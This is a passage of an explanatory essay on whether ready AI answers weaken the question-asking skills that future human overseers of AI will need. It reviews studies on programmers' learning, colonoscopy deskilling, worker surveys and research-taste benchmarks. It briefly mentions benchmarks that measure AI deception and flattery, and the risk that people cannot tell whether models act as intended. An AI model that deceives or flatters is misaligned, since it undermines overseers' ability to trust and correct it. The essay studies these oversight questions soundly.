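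Stated uncertainty is the best choice for someone deciding what to believe, if the assistant expresses uncertainty only when it has reason to. Kim and colleagues' participants relied less on wrong answers when the assistant did this, which matters more for a question about medicine than for one about leaves.

There is least evidence on how to get people to ask better questions, because few studies have measured what people ask after the experiment ends. The approaches that look most promising are open cues, having people write down their own goals, and occasionally asking a reflective question when someone wants advice or is planning research. Socratic prompting looks less promising than its name suggests, because the tutor ends up asking most of the questions. A student looking for a science project topic would probably get the most from the third reply about maple leaves, because it raises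 a question biologists still disagree about.

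## The questions future overseers of AI will need to ask

How an assistant answers matters most to people who will later have to manage without it. Overseers, the people responsible for checking and correcting the work of AI systems, may be in that position. Some researchers worry that ready answers will leave future overseers less able to do the job. The argument has four steps:

1. Overseeing an AI system means asking questions that the system did not suggest.
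2. People learn to ask such questions by practising in the field.
3. Ready answers reduce that practice.
4. So later overseers may ask worse questions than today's.

Researchers have fairly good evidence that people practise less over an hour or so when answers are readily available. They have much less evidence on what happens to people's judgement afterwards, and none from studies that follow overseers over years.

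### What the system leaves out

Suppose an AI system rewrites a hospital's booking software and reports that the new version is faster and passes all 200 tests. The report prompts questions about the speed and the tests. A programmer who has maintained booking software might ask about a case the report doesn't mention, the night the clocks go back, when 1:30 a.m. comes twice and two patients could get the same slot.

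The claim that overseers need such questions rests mostly on argument. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* points out that if models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, people could find it very hard to tell whether the models are acting as intended. There is some direct evidence that checking AI answers takes knowledge of the subject. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work, and 58 described barriers to inspecting its answers, such as not knowing the field well enough.

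Overseers have fewer questions to ask where a computer can do the checking. If an AI system writes a formal proof, a program can verify every line, and the overseer mainly has to ask whether the theorem is the one they wanted. Software tests check less, because someone has to think of a possible failure before anyone can write a test for it.

### Programmers learning a new tool

The most direct evidence on practice comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps printing the seconds while other code runs. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions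 and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which are skills people need to check AI-written code.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin call a 17% difference, though it is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on debugging, and the AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The median programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median programmer without it. Fixing some of the errors required understanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more by fixing them alone. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because they didn't vary the number of errors separately.

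They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
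| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These scores average about 51%, which would put the group without AI at roughly 66%. So the seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as people without an assistant. But the groups are very small, and people chose their own approach. Better programmers may be more inclined to ask about concepts, in which case the type of question explains less of the difference than it appears to from the table.

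The four people at the bottom asked the assistant between 5 and 15 things each, so they might have ranked among the most curious in a study that counted questions. One of the debugging requests that Shen and Tamkin list begins "Does that look right?", a question an overseer has to be able to answer without the assistant.

The participants earned a flat fee, had instructions to finish as fast as they could, and would probably never need Trio again. Like participants in the experiments that found shallower learning from chatbots, they had little reason to go further than the task required. Someone who had to maintain the code for a year might have asked more questions. Some participants did spend several minutes rereading the instructions and rewording a query, which may have taught them something. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm to learning, because agents that do the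 whole job from one instruction would remove much of that effort.

### Doctors who had used AI

Spending an hour learning a software library is very different from working in a field for years. Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, come closer to showing what happens to experienced people at work. Many clinics now use software that points out possible growths on the screen during the exam.

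*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers told The Hospitalist that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop wasn't due to beginners failing to learn.

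The result may have other causes. Once a centre has the software, the patients whom doctors still examine without it may differ from earlier patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Rates fell more in centres where they started higher, which would happen if some of those starting rates were high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study as the only direct evidence it found on skill after exposure to AI.

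A Norwegian trial has since pointed the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
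|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. This is good news, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to a rate of about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve in the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases. Without a comparison group that never had the software, the trial can't show whether AI slowed their progress.

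Neither study recorded any questions. Spotting a growth is a form of noticing, which is only the first step toward asking a question. A programmer has to notice that the software stores local times before asking about the clocks, but may notice and still not ask.

### What workers report about their own checking

The survey by Lee and colleagues covers many more occupations. Its 319 workers described 936 tasks they had used AI for and reported thinking critically in about 59% of them. Critical thinking here included refining a request, checking an answer against other sources and deciding which parts to use.

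People who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report critical thinking. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds were about half as high, so a 60% chance of reporting it would drop to about 43%. For each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone, the odds were about 30% higher.

This fits the worry, since people who feel able to do a job seem more willing to question how an AI system has done it. But 55 of the workers said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial, and people are probably most confident in AI on those tasks. Confidence also isn't the same as skill, and in Fisher's experiments, people who had just searched the web overestimated what they could explain. Lee and colleagues also relied on what workers remembered and chose to report.

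### Judging which questions matter

An overseer with limited time also has to decide which questions to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make a similar judgement about AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. A model then had to pick which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

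Before any discussion, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After they talked in pairs, agreement among those who felt strongly confident was 68%. Some disagreements had come from misreading a proposal, and others were real differences about what would work. The test uses only 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. On these clearer cases, the estimate for human researchers is 77%.

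The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, give or take about 10 points. Most of the others did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the strongest models of the time on general tests of AI agents. This kind of judgement therefore doesn't seem to improve automatically with general ability.

Baig and colleagues told both researchers and models not to judge proposals by how well they answered the question that motivated them. When two proposals shared a question, the models tended to do this anyway. They chose correctly 17 percentage points more often when they couldn't see the question, although with 18 pairs that is only about three more correct choices. If the pattern is real, the models were judging how well a proposal answers its question, whereas an overseer also has to judge whether it is the right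 question.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither people nor models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore reflect shared first impressions.

The test partly supports the overseer argument. If people judge better than AI, losing their judgement would be harmful because nothing can yet replace it. But the test compares experts with other experts, so it doesn't show that they learned this judgement through practice or that their choices were right. Scoring newcomers and veterans on the same pairs would be a simple way to see whether experience helps.

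### Whether assistants can train overseers

An assistant that answers any question can also explain how a system works and why a check matters. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with detection software did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. The group was very small, but the result is the opposite of what the overseer argument predicts. The programmers who used the assistant only for conceptual questions also learned about as much as those without one.

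This reply works only if people use assistants to learn even when their job doesn't reward it. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 13 of the 319 workers mentioned building their skills as a reason to think critically, while 44 said they lacked the time. One of the 44, a sales worker with a daily quota, used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the result. Optional Socratic tutors had the same problem in schools. Design may help a little. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on their own thinking reduces how much they offload to AI assistants.

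The training also has to cover faults missing from the assistant's answers. If those answers never mention that software can fail on the night the clocks go back, a trainee who learned everything from them won't think of it. Trainees would probably still need some contact with people who have seen software fail.

### Whether routine answers leave time for harder checks

If Kelly's side of the debate is right, overseers who spend less time on syntax should have more time for questions that matter. Interviews with junior programmers show some sign of this. In 12 of the 13 interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), questions about how to implement something or which library to choose had disappeared because AI answers them. The programmers still asked senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and the overall design.

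These remaining questions are closer to what an overseer asks. But people may not be asking more of them than before, as with the hard questions on Stack Overflow, and asking colleagues routine questions also taught people things they hadn't asked about. A junior who asks which library to use may hear that the team dropped one last year after it lost customers' data. Most of the interviewees also said that learning with AI tends to be shallower.

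The reply holds only if people spend the saved time on harder checks and can make those checks without having done the routine work. On the first condition, workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues said that AI reduced the effort of evaluating ideas and quality in 55% of the relevant tasks and increased it in 16%. The lower effort could mean that AI made them better at evaluating or that they did less of it.

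On the second point, Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's general argument about automation. When a machine handles the routine cases and leaves the exceptions to a person, the person loses the practice needed to handle those exceptions. The programmer who asks about the clocks may well have learned to do so by fixing that fault in the past.

The calculator studies are more encouraging. Most pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept their pencil-and-paper skills. Overseers might keep their skills too if employers had them do some work without AI, though employers have an incentive not to.

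### Whether AI can propose the questions

If people get worse at thinking of questions, an AI system could supply them, and an overseer would only have to choose among them. AI does well at proposing ideas when a test can show which ones work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose ways to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks already measure in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for and to much larger models.

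Somebody had already decided that those ten failures mattered and built a way to measure them. AI does less well when it has to find what is worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that six language models based on the research literature up to 2025 with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models found the directions each field took, but rarely the concrete approaches.

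A question can be good even if no published work has taken it up. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this by having experts rate the proposals without knowing which came from AI. The experts gave the lowest ratings to ideas that appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the unusual ideas were mostly weak, though experts can also misjudge unusual ideas.

How a person words a request still affects what the AI finds. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones, down from 100%. Newer models may do better, but someone who doesn't know to ask for harsh criticism could get far less of it.

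This reply therefore holds only if the AI suggests the questions that matter, and the person can recognise them in a list and doesn't assume the list is complete. Preschoolers who heard "This is how my toy works!" stopped looking for what else it did, and a busy reviewer given ten suggested checks might likewise stop looking for others.

### Following overseers for longer

No study has yet followed overseers for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why existing research can't fill the gap. Controlled trials can measure whether people form a skill, but only on a small scale. Records of how people use AI at work cover far more people, but they mostly show them using skills they already have. A firm's data could look excellent for years while its experienced staff checked the AI's work and its new staff never learned how.

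Researchers could recruit people as they start reviewing AI work and randomly assign some of them to do part of the reviewing without AI assistance. Once a year, everyone would review a piece of work with known faults and write down their questions before reading the system's account of it. Experienced reviewers would then judge the questions without knowing who asked them. The hardest part would be keeping the yearly test relevant, because the work people check in the first year may be very different from the work they check in the fifth.
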